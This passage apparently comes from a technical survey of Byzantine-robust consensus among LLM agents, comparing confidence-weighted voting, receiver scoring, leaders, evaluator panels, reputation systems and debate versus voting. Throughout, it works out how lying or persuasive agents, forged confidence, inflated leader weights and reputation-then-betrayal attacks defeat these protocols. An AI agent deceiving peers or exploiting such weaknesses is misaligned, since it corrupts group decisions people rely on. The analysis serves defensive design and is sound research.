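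Zheng and colleagues compare their agents with conventional ones, which failed when more than two or three were malicious. They attribute their agents' better results to language models' scepticism towards false messages. But they supplied the conventional agents' responses directly and, judging by the figures, the malicious ones were always wrong. The weaker language models were often right, so the two groups didn't face the same faults.

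The task was different as well. Suppose the agents must find the two prime factors of a large number. One honest agent can defeat six liars, since anyone can multiply the proposed factors to check an answer. This is external validity with an ideal test. The one-third bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to nodes that have no such test and must rely on one another's reports. The hidden-state classifier provides an imperfect test, so it puts the problem somewhere between these two cases.

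When six of seven nodes are faulty, only one honest node remains, so agreement among honest nodes is automatic. Agreement is difficult only when there are at least two honest nodes. A protocol that tolerates up to six faults must also work with three liars and four honest nodes, or with one liar and six honest nodes. CP-WBFT with self-reported confidence fails when there is one liar, which should be the easiest of these cases.

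### One liar with perfect confidence

Suppose six honest agents each answer A and report a confidence of 0.9. A seventh agent lies, answering B and reporting 1.0. Every agent receives every other agent's message.

In the first step, each honest agent finds a more confident neighbour, so all six adopt B. The group is now unanimous, and the protocol returns B. B would still win without the first step, because its mean confidence would be 1.0 and A's would be 0.9.

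Adding honest agents does not help either. Six hundred of them reporting 0.9 would still lose to the same liar reporting 1.0, because the protocol compares means. When agents report their own confidence, no group is large enough to guarantee that it can tolerate a single liar. Honest agents could force a tie by also reporting 1.0, and would then win because they outnumber the liar, but their confidence would no longer carry any information.

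The honest agents switched because the rule required it. The liar gave no reasons, so it didn't persuade anyone. Conventional programs would have switched too, so a collapse under this protocol isn't evidence that language models are gullible.

A simple repair is to drop the first step and add up the confidences instead of averaging them. In the example, A then has a total of 5.4 and B has 1.0. If f liars all report 1.0 and the honest agents support A with a mean confidence of c, A wins when

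(n − f)c > f.

This condition is an ordinary honest majority when c = 1 and becomes n > 3f when c = 0.5. In a group of seven with three liars, the four honest agents win if they report confidence of 0.9 but lose if they report 0.7. Weighting by confidence therefore makes the group easier to attack on questions where honest agents admit they are unsure.

### Scoring by the receiver

Lee and colleagues criticise CP-WBFT for trusting what agents report about themselves. In their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the messages it receives and ignores any confidence that the sender claims. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent is assumed to have. The protocol works as follows:

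1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells it to solve the problem independently, compare the result with the proposed answer, and reply with a single number.
2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours, who score it with the same prompt.
3. Each agent discards up to F of its neighbours' answers, starting with the lowest score. It discards only answers that it scored below its own.
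4. The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores, highest first, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its own if it believes that it is correct.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for six rounds and score their own new answers each time. Lee and colleagues count one model call per agent at the start and two per round, which makes 91 calls for seven agents, compared with seven for a plain vote.

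In the example with one liar, an honest agent might score its own answer, A, at 0.9, the other honest answers at about the same, and the liar's B at 0.2. The agent discards B, and the liar's claim to be completely certain has no effect.

This filter resembles trimming, but it removes only low-scoring answers. Self-Anchored Consensus treats a high score as a sign of quality, so it never discards an answer that the receiver scores above its own.

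### Networks that survive the filter

Filtering can disconnect a network if each agent hears from only some of the others. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) introduced r-robustness, a measure of how well a network withstands this. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group.

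The usual measure, connectivity, is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network, and it can be misleading here. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network of two equal groups in which every node is linked to all the others in its group and to one partner in the other group. With ten nodes, splitting this network requires removing five, yet it is only 1-robust. Suppose one group holds the number 0, the other holds 1, and each node discards one extreme value from each end. Every node then discards its partner's number, so neither group ever changes, even if no node is faulty.

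A fully connected network is the most robust kind. With seven agents, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, and each member has at least four neighbours outside the group, so the network is 4-robust. In general, a fully connected network of n nodes has a robustness of n/2, rounded up.

Other networks are harder to assess, because the definition covers every pair of groups. A network of seven nodes has 966 such pairs, and one of thirty has about 100 trillion. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. They also found that large random networks usually gain robustness and connectivity at the same density, so examples like the two groups above are exceptional.

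Lee and colleagues establish two properties by requiring the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which allows F = 3 for seven fully connected agents.

In an (F + 1)-robust network, every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering. For a reliable agent, every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent. Suppose instead that a Byzantine neighbour's answer with a lower score remained. The agent would then have discarded F other answers that scored no higher. At most F − 1 of these could come from other Byzantine neighbours, so at least one came from a reliable agent. This contradicts the assumption that the remaining answer scored below every reliable agent's answer.

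The proof relies on the receiver's score for its own answer, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts out wrong. If such an agent scores its own answer at 0.1, it keeps a lie it scores at 0.2, even if it scores every reliable answer at 0.9.

The other property is that even if every agent discards F incoming messages, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The source or the intermediaries may be liars, so this property doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable agents stay connected with one another. In a fully connected group of seven agents with three liars and F = 3, each honest agent has three honest neighbours. If it scores them below both itself and the liars, it discards all three of their messages and hears only from liars.

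The earlier condition for trimming numbers in a partly connected network rules this out. It requires the network to remain (F + 1)-robust, in LeBlanc and colleagues' terms, when the liars are removed. In a fully connected network, that takes at least 2F + 1 honest nodes, or n ≥ 3F + 1 in total, which is the one-third bound again. Lee and colleagues' condition requires only n ≥ 2F + 1, which is weaker because they don't prove that the agents will agree.

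### The two methods compared

Lee and colleagues tested both protocols on their groups of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one liar, and once with three liars and no weaker agents. The liars reported a confidence of 1.0 every time, which matters only under CP-WBFT. These are the results for the stronger agents in fully connected groups:

| Questions | Stronger model | Liars | Accuracy under CP-WBFT, before and after | Accuracy under Self-Anchored Consensus, before and after |
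|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 500 from MATH | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The forged confidence had the effect expected from the example. On the AIME problems, one liar made the stronger agents lose every correct answer. They kept a few correct answers on the common-sense questions, perhaps because half of those were true-or-false questions, which a liar can answer correctly by accident.

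Self-Anchored Consensus prevented nearly all of this damage. It also stayed accurate when Lee and colleagues varied the number of liars on 30 problems from MATH. Most of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 87% of the problems when there was one liar, 83% when there were two and 93% when there were three. A group of nine with one liar also scored 87%. With only 30 problems, these differences could easily be due to chance.

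The new method was less effective at correcting mistaken agents. On the 100 MATH problems, the weaker agents improved only from 26% to 34%. The group's final majority answer was right on 80% of the problems, so a weaker agent would have done far better by copying the majority than by scoring the answers itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may score correct answers below its own wrong one and discard them.

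The figures for the last round also hide large swings along the way. The table shows the stronger agents' accuracy after each round of Self-Anchored Consensus, for the common-sense questions and for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 83% | 67% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 70% | 83% |
| RTE, Qwen3-4B | 79% | 70% | 77% | 70% | 78% | 69% | 79% |

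In both tests, accuracy was lower after every odd round than after the even rounds before and after it. Stopping the discussion after five rounds would have lowered the stronger agents' accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. Agents may be adopting one another's answers at the same time and then switching back, like the two camps that swap sides in the earlier example. The swings were much smaller on the mathematics problems. Still, an operator using this method would want a rule for when to stop, which the proofs don't provide.

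The HMMT result is the most relevant to current models. Since all four honest agents started with the right answer, a vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four to three. After six rounds of discussion, the honest majority was right on 93% of problems, or 28 out of 30. The honest agents' average accuracy was also 93%, which suggests that all four ended up wrong on the same two problems, as we would expect from copies of one model. Lee and colleagues don't report a run without liars, so we can't tell whether the liars caused these errors or the honest agents would have talked themselves out of the right answers anyway.

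### When an argument fools the scorer

In each round, the liars in these experiments sent an answer that a weaker model had given to a different question, and they didn't argue for it. On the MATH problems, the agents were also prompted to reply with a numerical answer, which left little room for persuasion. The comparison shows that receivers can ignore forged confidence and reject irrelevant answers, but it didn't test how well they resist a false argument written to convince them.

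Suppose a receiver holds the correct answer A. It has two honest neighbours, who also answer A, and one neighbour that is a liar. The liar answers B and supports it with a polished but false proof. The receiver uses F = 1:

| Sender | Answer | Receiver's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver itself | A | 0.80 | Kept |
| Honest neighbour with a good explanation | A | 0.75 | Kept |
| Honest neighbour with a short explanation | A | 0.70 | Discarded |
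| Liar with a false proof | B | 0.95 | Kept |

The filter removes an honest answer and ranks the lie first. The model is then prompted to prefer answers with higher scores, so in this case the receiver would have been safer without the filter.

The example is consistent with Lee and colleagues' proof, because every remaining answer has a score of at least 0.70, the lowest score of any reliable agent. The proof limits how low a remaining answer can score, but it doesn't establish whether a high score means that an answer is true. It would be equally valid if the receiver scored answers by their length.

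Ju and colleagues tested both methods in a group of three honest agents and one trained persuader. The honest agents' accuracy fell from about 68% to 25% without any defence, to 32% under CP-WBFT, and to 37% under Self-Anchored Consensus, which therefore prevented only about a quarter of the loss. The network's connectivity doesn't explain the remaining loss, because four fully connected agents are 2-robust, which is all that Self-Anchored Consensus requires for one dishonest agent.

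The instruction to solve the problem before scoring offers some protection, because an agent that finds the correct answer itself has good reason to give the liar a low score. But such an agent has little need of its neighbours. An agent that can't solve the problem has to judge the arguments it receives, and that is where a liar has the best chance of fooling it. The method is most useful on problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Software, which can't be persuaded by arguments, can also check some of these answers.

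Raising F doesn't help against a convincing liar, because the filter discards only answers that score below the receiver's own. Adding honest agents may not help much either. If they all run the same model, a false proof that one of them scores at 0.95 will probably get a similar score from the rest.

To know how many agents a group can tolerate losing this way, an operator would have to measure how many honest agents score the same false answer above the correct one. This number is close to what He and Yu call e, and a better argument can raise either one. Taking the scores from separate evaluators or from each agent's past record would change whom the liar has to fool.

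## Leaders, evaluators, ledgers and reputation

In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. Five other systems give a larger role to a leader, to separate evaluators or to a record of past behaviour. BlockAgents (2024) stores answers and verdicts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can secretly alter. In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a leader proposes an answer and the other agents cast votes of unequal weight on it. In Aegean, from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a leader circulates answers until enough agents settle on one. DecentLLMs, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), replaces the leader with a panel of evaluators. *MiniRep* (Zhang,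 Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each agent by its past behaviour and the quality of its current answer.

| System | Who proposes | Who judges | Faults considered | Claimed limit or voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockAgents | Workers | Evaluators, one of which leads | Malicious agents | A majority of evaluators must approve |
| Luo and colleagues | The leader | The other agents | Malicious agents | n = 3f + 1 |
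| Aegean | All agents | The same agents, as they revise | Crashes only | 3 crashes among 7 agents |
| DecentLLMs | Workers | Evaluators | Malicious workers and evaluators | Slightly less than half of each group |
| MiniRep | All agents | Software that includes two small trained models | Malicious agents | No proven limit; tests used 3 attackers among 10 agents |

### A leader and a weighted vote

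In the protocol of Luo and colleagues, the agent that receives a user's question becomes the leader. The question then goes through these steps:

1. The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other agents, the followers.
2. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes against the leader only if it judges its own answer to be better.
3. The leader adds up the weights of the votes in favour, including its own. If they exceed two thirds of the total, it sends out a signed proof of the result.
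4. The followers check the proof and confirm it. If the confirmations also exceed two thirds by weight, the leader's answer becomes final.

The sequence resembles Castro and Liskov's, but here an agent's vote is its opinion of an answer's quality. An agent's weight combines a score for its past answers with a score for its trustworthiness. The leader sets both scores and may revise them at the start of each round. Luo and colleagues describe no way for followers to check the weights. A lying leader could therefore give itself and its accomplices more than two thirds of the total weight and approve any answer, without persuading anyone.

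Even fairly assigned weights can break the guarantee. The proof assumes that any 2f + 1 of the n agents have a combined weight of (2f + 1)/n, which is true only if all weights are equal. Suppose two of seven agents are liars, as the bound allows. Each liar has earned 25% of the weight through a good record, and each of the five honest agents has 10%. The liars and two honest agents have 70% of the weight, and the liars and the other three have 80%. Both shares exceed two thirds, so the group could approve two conflicting answers. The group can rule this out only if the liars hold no more than a third of the weight, however few of them there are.

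Unequal weights can also reduce the number of agents that liars must persuade. In this example, two liars need to persuade only two others, whereas with equal weights they would need three to reach five votes out of seven.

A follower has some protection because it writes its own answer before it votes. But a vote in favour only means that the follower thinks its own answer is no better. Jo and Park point out that a group can therefore approve a mediocre answer even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose seven agents have equal weights and judge quality perfectly. If the agent with the third-best answer leads, it votes for its own answer and so do the four agents with worse ones. The answer passes with five of the seven votes, although two agents had better answers.

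Luo and colleagues measure security by the probability that the leader's answer gets the required two thirds. This is a poor measure, because a group that approved every lie would score 100%. Unequal weights don't in themselves raise the score. If ten independent agents with equal weights each have a 90% chance of approving an answer, at least seven of them approve it 98.7% of the time. If one agent held all the weight, the rate would fall to 90%. The simulated groups still did better when trust was less equal, probably because of other parts of the simulation, such as choosing five trusted agents out of ten as voters. Luo and colleagues also drew the trust scores from a normal distribution, so the simulation can't show whether agents get the trust they deserve.

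Luo and colleagues also tested real models. Fifteen volunteers rated the protocol's answers 20.5% higher than those of a single randomly chosen model, and 8.8% higher than those of a group without the protocol. In another test, four models proposed ways to avoid 20 traffic accidents. The proposals that won the vote averaged 92 points out of 100, compared with 86–88 for the individual models. This suggests that models can recognise good answers from others, but the researchers don't mention a lying model in either test.

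### What a ledger adds

BlockAgents, as Jo and Park describe it, divides agents into workers, which propose answers, and evaluators, which judge those answers. The first evaluator to publish a valid block, containing its verdicts and the workers' rewards, becomes the leader. The evaluators then debate the block over several rounds, and it joins the blockchain if a majority votes for it. If the leader can't win a majority within a set number of rounds, another evaluator takes over.

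A persuasive liar could exploit this. If it leads a group of seven evaluators, it has to convince only three others, and it gets several rounds to do so. The race to publish first may also favour liars, because they can make up their verdicts without reading the answers.

The ledger gives all agents the same record of signed votes, so no agent can show different votes to two others or later deny having cast one. If the group makes a bad decision, an auditor can find out who supported it. But valid signatures don't make a verdict true, and the ledger preserves false verdicts along with true ones.

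Luo and colleagues report that BlockAgents kept the accuracy loss from poisoning attacks below 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5%. These attacks plant harmful data or hidden triggers, so the figures don't measure how often a false argument convinced the evaluators.

Bad leaders can also greatly delay a group's decisions. Jo and Park simulated a worst case in which one malicious leader follows another. The time to reach a decision grew almost in proportion to the number of malicious leaders, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless. Lee and colleagues list leader-based coordination among the methods an adversary can manipulate.

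### Revision that never makes an answer worse

Aegean's leader collects answers instead of proposing one. It waits until a majority of the agents have replied, then sends their answers and reasoning to all the agents. Each agent reads them and writes a new answer, and the process repeats.

In Aegean, an operator can require at least α agents to give the same answer for β rounds in a row. Suppose α and β are both 2, and three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. The majority for 17 lasted only one round, so Aegean doesn't accept 17. If 13 keeps its majority in the next round, it becomes the group's answer.

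Ruan and colleagues prove that each answer Aegean gives is at least as good as any it gave before. The proof assumes that an agent that reads a set of answers will write one at least as good as the best in the set, a property they call reasoning refinement. If this held, no liar could talk an agent into a wrong answer while a correct one was in the set, and a single correct answer would make every agent correct after one round of reading.

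To test the assumption, Ruan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and a much weaker Llama model read each other's answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), general academic questions (MMLU) and competition problems (AIME):

| Questions | Llama's accuracy, before and after | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, before and after | Answers that DeepSeek-R1 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88% → 96% | 98% → 98% | 1 of 100 |
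| MMLU | 43% → 79% | 62% → 63% | 1 of 100 |
| AIME | 3% → 54% | 70% → 72% | 10 of 90 |

They conclude that the results support the assumption, but the AIME results contradict it. DeepSeek-R1 began with correct answers to 63 of the 90 problems, so Llama should have answered at least 63 correctly after reading DeepSeek-R1's answers. It answered 49 correctly, so on at least 14 problems it read a correct answer and still gave a wrong one.

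The results support the weaker claim that a strong model seldom adopts a weaker model's mistakes, but Llama was not trying to mislead the other model. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, a trained persuader made honest agents lose at least 63% of their correct answers, so reasoning refinement is a poor assumption when some agents lie.

Ruan and colleagues designed Aegean for agents that may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. Under those conditions, it cuts the average wait by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while keeping accuracy within 2.5% of other methods.

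Aegean saves time by not waiting for slow agents, but this would also help a liar. On AIME problems, the fastest of three models took 6 seconds per round and the slowest took 371. A liar that replies immediately will almost always be in the set that everyone reads, while a slow, careful agent may be left out.

The stopping rule also offers little protection. It filters out short-lived agreement, but Amayuelas and colleagues found that agents that adopted a wrong answer didn't return to the correct one. With α and β both set to 2, one liar and one agent that stays persuaded can get a false answer accepted.

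### Evaluators and the geometric median

Workers in DecentLLMs answer the question without seeing one another's answers, so they can't persuade each other. Each evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five problems: factual contradictions, invented facts, failure to follow instructions, departures from the context and faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them, and the answer with the highest total wins.

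Jo and Park combine the scores with a geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the evaluators' scores is smallest. Each evaluator pulls this point towards its own scores with equal force, however far away they are, so a dishonest evaluator gains little by giving an extremely low score instead of a moderately low one. If each answer has only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

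Suppose five evaluators each give one score out of 100 to a true answer, A, and a false answer, B. The last evaluator on the list is a liar in some cases:

| Case | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average for A and B | Median for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One liar | 70, 75, 65, 80, 0 | 50, 45, 55, 50, 100 | 58 and 60 | 70 and 50 |
| No liar, but B's argument impresses three evaluators | 70, 75, 65, 80, 70 | 95, 90, 85, 50, 50 | 72 and 74 | 70 and 85 |
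| One liar, and B's argument impresses two honest evaluators | 70, 75, 65, 80, 0 | 95, 90, 55, 50, 100 | 58 and 78 | 70 and 90 |

A single liar can make B win if the group uses the average, but not if it uses the median. The median fails once B's argument has persuaded a majority, even if every evaluator is honest. If one of the five evaluators is a liar, the argument has to persuade only two of the others. An evaluator that believes a false proof does as much damage as one that lies, so liars and persuaded evaluators together must stay below half. Similar models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them may well believe the same false proof.

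DecentLLMs requires only an honest majority, which is a weaker condition than the classical one-third bound. The two are consistent because DecentLLMs assumes signed messages and a known limit on message delays, and the classical theory also requires only an honest majority under those assumptions.

Jo and Park tested the method's resistance to hostile evaluators on a single question, with ten workers and eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They then added hostile evaluators, up to a total of seven, each of which gave 100 points to the one hostile worker and none to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators and failed with seven, although the eight honest ones were still a majority. This matches Jo and Park's stated limit of six faulty evaluators out of 15.

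The ordinary median of the total scores would still have ranked a correct answer first with seven liars. Their seven zeros would have lowered each honest worker's median to the lowest score it got from an honest evaluator, which was 66 for the two best answers, both correct. Their seven scores of 100 would have raised the hostile worker's median to its highest honest score, 39. The geometric median probably did worse because it combines five scores at once. The liars' scores all shift it in exactly the same direction, while honest evaluators disagree about individual criteria and partly cancel each other out.

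The hostile worker did not try to persuade the evaluators. Jo and Park produced its answer by inserting advertisements into a normal one and changing numbers at random, and they acknowledge that the evaluators could easily see something was wrong. An honest worker's wrong answer was a harder test. Five of the eight honest evaluators gave it at least 82 points, and it ranked above two correct answers. A false proof written to impress the evaluators might score even higher.

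A hostile worker could also attack its rivals, because each evaluator reads all the answers in one prompt. Jo and Park suggest that evaluators could debate to bring their scores closer together. Debate might make the median more reliable, but would also let hostile evaluators argue with honest ones.

DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from a difficult academic test. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a leader who needs a two-thirds vote and 50 for one who needs a majority. They didn't run the leader-based protocols but assumed that the leader always proposed an answer ranked just high enough to pass, so the comparison exaggerates DecentLLMs' advantage over a typical leader.

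### A proof that the paper doesn't contain

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes a design and some experiments, and takes the fault limit of the geometric median from earlier work. Chu's survey credits Jo and Park with a proof that language-model agents, whose outputs are partly random, need verification methods that no classical protocol provides, but their paper doesn't contain such a proof.

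Workers and evaluators in this design send their answers and scores by Byzantine reliable broadcast, a classical protocol that prevents a liar from sending different versions to different evaluators. The protocol works with agents whose output is random because it only has to deliver what an agent has written, and the agent doesn't have to write the same thing twice.

Randomness affects the quality of the answers and scores. Jo and Park deal with this by assuming that an honest agent's answers are no stranger than a known probability distribution would predict. This assumption would be hard to justify in a debate, where an honest agent's answers also depend on what the liars write. Jo and Park mention the unpredictability of language models as a challenge for future work, but they don't prove that classical protocols can't handle it.

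### Attackers that wait

A reputation system gives more weight to agents that have done well in the past. An attacker can exploit this by answering honestly until it has earned a good reputation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, seven agents answer a geometry problem correctly, while three attackers with excellent reputations agree on a wrong answer. If each attacker has three times the weight of an honest agent, the wrong answer wins nine to seven.

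MiniRep therefore checks the current answers before they can affect the result. A program estimates the quality of each answer, partly from its agreement with the others and partly from the assessment of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Another small model checks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tells readers to ignore their instructions. Unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues, MiniRep doesn't use an agent's stated confidence.

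The program then multiplies the weight an agent has earned in the past by

exp(3(q − m) − 8r),

where q is the estimated quality of its answer on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the median quality in the group, and r is a penalty for suspected manipulation. Flagged agents lose almost all their weight. MiniRep also limits the influence of copies. Three equally trusted copies of one model together get at most 1.11 times the weight of a single copy.

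Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them attackers, on 100 tasks of each kind. They compared MiniRep with a majority vote and six other methods, including four established reputation systems:

| Task | Majority vote, without and with attackers | Best method other than MiniRep, with attackers | MiniRep, without and with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% → 43.8% | 54.4% | 66.8% → 62.0% |
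| Programming | 79.5% → 51.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% → 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions in text, exact matches | 18.5% → 10.7% | 19.6% | 21.8% → 21.2% |

The advantage was clear in mathematics, but in programming one of the older reputation systems did almost as well. The small language model had also been trained on five of the seven kinds of attack used in the tests, though on different tasks.

In some of the programming tests, the attackers answered honestly for 30 tasks and lied on the remaining 70. MiniRep solved 81–82% of the problems, 1 to 3 percentage points more than the best alternative. But an attacker that lies 70 times in a row gives the system many chances to learn. MiniRep updates an agent's reputation only after the group has answered, so it can catch an agent's first lie only by checking the current answer. If an attacker saves its only lie for an important decision, losing reputation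 afterward won't undo the damage.

The agents in these tests never debated, so they couldn't persuade one another. Zhang and colleagues stored each agent's answer once and gave every method the same set, so each attacker could affect only its own answer. They also let the program flag at most three of the ten agents for suspicious answers, the same as the number of attackers. If the attackers had persuaded two honest agents, at least two of the five wrong answers would have gone unflagged.

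Debate could even turn the reputation system against honest agents. If a liar persuades most of the group, agents that keep the correct answer agree with fewer of the others. Their estimated quality falls, so they lose weight in the current vote and reputation in later ones. The small language model can counteract this, since its verdict normally makes up three quarters of the quality estimate. But it has only 1.5 billion parameters, and it would have to detect the flaw in an argument that had just convinced larger models. If it failed, a false answer might get a quality score of 0.8 and a correct but poorly explained one 0.4. With equal reputations and penalties, the false answer would then have 3.3 times the weight of the correct one.

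## Voting without discussion and checks from outside the group

A liar in a debate can change votes besides its own because the other agents read its argument before they give their final answers. The simplest fix is to have each agent answer alone, with software that reveals no answers until it has all of them. The group then decides by a majority vote on these first answers. Nobody can persuade an honest agent before it votes, so f liars contribute only f votes.

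Making every agent commit to its vote before seeing the others also keeps liars from seeing which wrong answer is most popular and joining it. In the earlier seven-agent example, two liars made B win by joining the two honest agents who already held it. If the liars had to commit without seeing the other votes and chose C, A would win with three votes against two each for B and C. This protection is weaker if the liars can guess the most common mistake, and it disappears on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

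A group without a trusted coordinator can use a cryptographic commitment to keep answers hidden until every agent has committed to one. Each agent publishes a hash of its answer combined with a random string, then reveals the answer and the string once all the hashes are in. The others can't read the answer from the hash, but they can check afterwards that the revealed answer and string match it. A dishonest agent may still refuse to reveal its answer, in which case the group treats it as silent.

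When agents vote without discussion, honest agents cannot correct one another. Whether voting without discussion is better depends on how many errors discussion would correct and how many it would cause.

### A yes-or-no question with seven agents

Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all seven are honest, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If two collude to vote for the wrong answer, at least four of the five honest agents have to be right, which happens about 74% of the time.

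A single honest agent would do better than that, but the operator doesn't know which agents are honest. An agent picked at random from the seven would be right only 57% of the time. Adding honest agents quickly raises the group's accuracy. With two liars, a group of nine is right 85% of the time, and a group of 15 is back at 97%.

These figures assume independent errors, but similar models make correlated errors. If the honest agents were identical copies, they would all be right on the same 80% of questions and would always outvote the two liars, so the group would be right 80% of the time with or without the liars. Correlation this strong would lower the group's accuracy by 17 percentage points when there are no liars, but raise it by 6 points when there are two.

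The independent agents could also discuss the question before they vote. Liu and colleagues found that when three of five agents were colluding liars, 3.26% of the honest agents who started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. If the same share switches here and discussion corrects nobody, each honest agent is right about 77% of the time after the discussion, and the majority is right only 68% of the time.

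Corrections could make up for this. The switches turn 2.6% of all honest answers from right to wrong, and 20% were wrong to begin with, so discussion has to correct 13% of the wrong ones to break even. In general, if agents start out right with probability p and a share x of the right ones switch, the break-even correction rate is

xp / (1 − p).

| Right answers that become wrong | Majority right if discussion corrects nobody | Wrong answers that discussion must correct to break even |
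|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0% |
| 3.26% | 68% | 13% |
| 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 18% | 44% | 72% |
| 25% | 34% | 100% |

The weakest persuader that Ju and colleagues tested made honest agents lose at least 18% of their correct answers. At that rate, discussion would have to correct nearly three quarters of all errors to be worth having.

More accurate agents have fewer errors to correct, so they must correct a larger share of them to make up for right answers switched to wrong ones. At a switching rate of 3.26%, agents that start out right 90% of the time need to correct 29% of their errors. If they start out right more than 96.8% of the time, correcting every error wouldn't be enough.

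Discussion is also likely to correct mistakes most easily when the group least needs it. If one honest agent is wrong, it sees four right answers and two wrong ones and may well change its mind, but the group would have won that vote anyway. If two honest agents are wrong, the group loses by four votes to three. Each of those two sees three right answers and three wrong ones, while each correct agent sees only two right answers and four wrong ones. Even if discussion corrected every honest agent that was alone in its mistake, and no others, the group would be right 73.2% of the time, slightly less than the 73.7% it gets without discussion.

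Correction rates can exceed 13% when one agent is stronger than the others, because agents of similar ability can correct fewer of one another's mistakes. When Nilayam and colleagues put a stronger honest model on a panel with two Llama agents, about 27% of the Llama agents' first-round answers were switches to a correct answer.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods in groups of five copies of one model, none of them a liar. They used seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which reply people would prefer. These are the average scores:

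| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds in which a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the plain vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With the Llama agents, the plain vote still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. The evidence that debate is worse than voting is therefore mixed, but there is little evidence that debate is better.

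Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose each agent's urn holds eight balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 80% of the time. After each round, it adds a matching ball for each answer the group gave, including its own. With five such agents, it adds four right balls and one wrong one on average, which makes 12 right balls out of 15, or 80% again. A particular debate may go better or worse, but the expected share of right balls never changes, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

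Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Five agents that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree but leaves each of them right 80% of the time, their errors are no longer independent, and the majority is also right only 80% of the time.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. When AI reviewers from eight model families read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human reviewers' ratings, which can also be wrong.

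Choi and colleagues' model has no liars, but we can add them. With five honest agents and two liars, each urn gains an average of four right balls and three wrong ones in the first round. The expected share of right balls falls from 80% to 71%, then to 65% after the second round, and keeps falling as long as the debate continues.

The martingale result rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a good argument is no more persuasive than a bad one. The second is that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a stronger or better-informed peer. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or mathematician, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but much worse on school mathematics.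 With a larger Qwen model (32 billion parameters), the best debates and a vote performed almost equally well. All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

To see how much discussion could help at best, Choi and colleagues also froze each agent's answer once it was correct, so agents could correct mistakes but never abandon a right answer. After five rounds, the Qwen groups averaged 82.9%, six points more than the plain vote, but freezing correct answers required the answer key. When the researchers instead steered agents towards the previous majority, the average reached at most 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

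### Discussing only after a split vote

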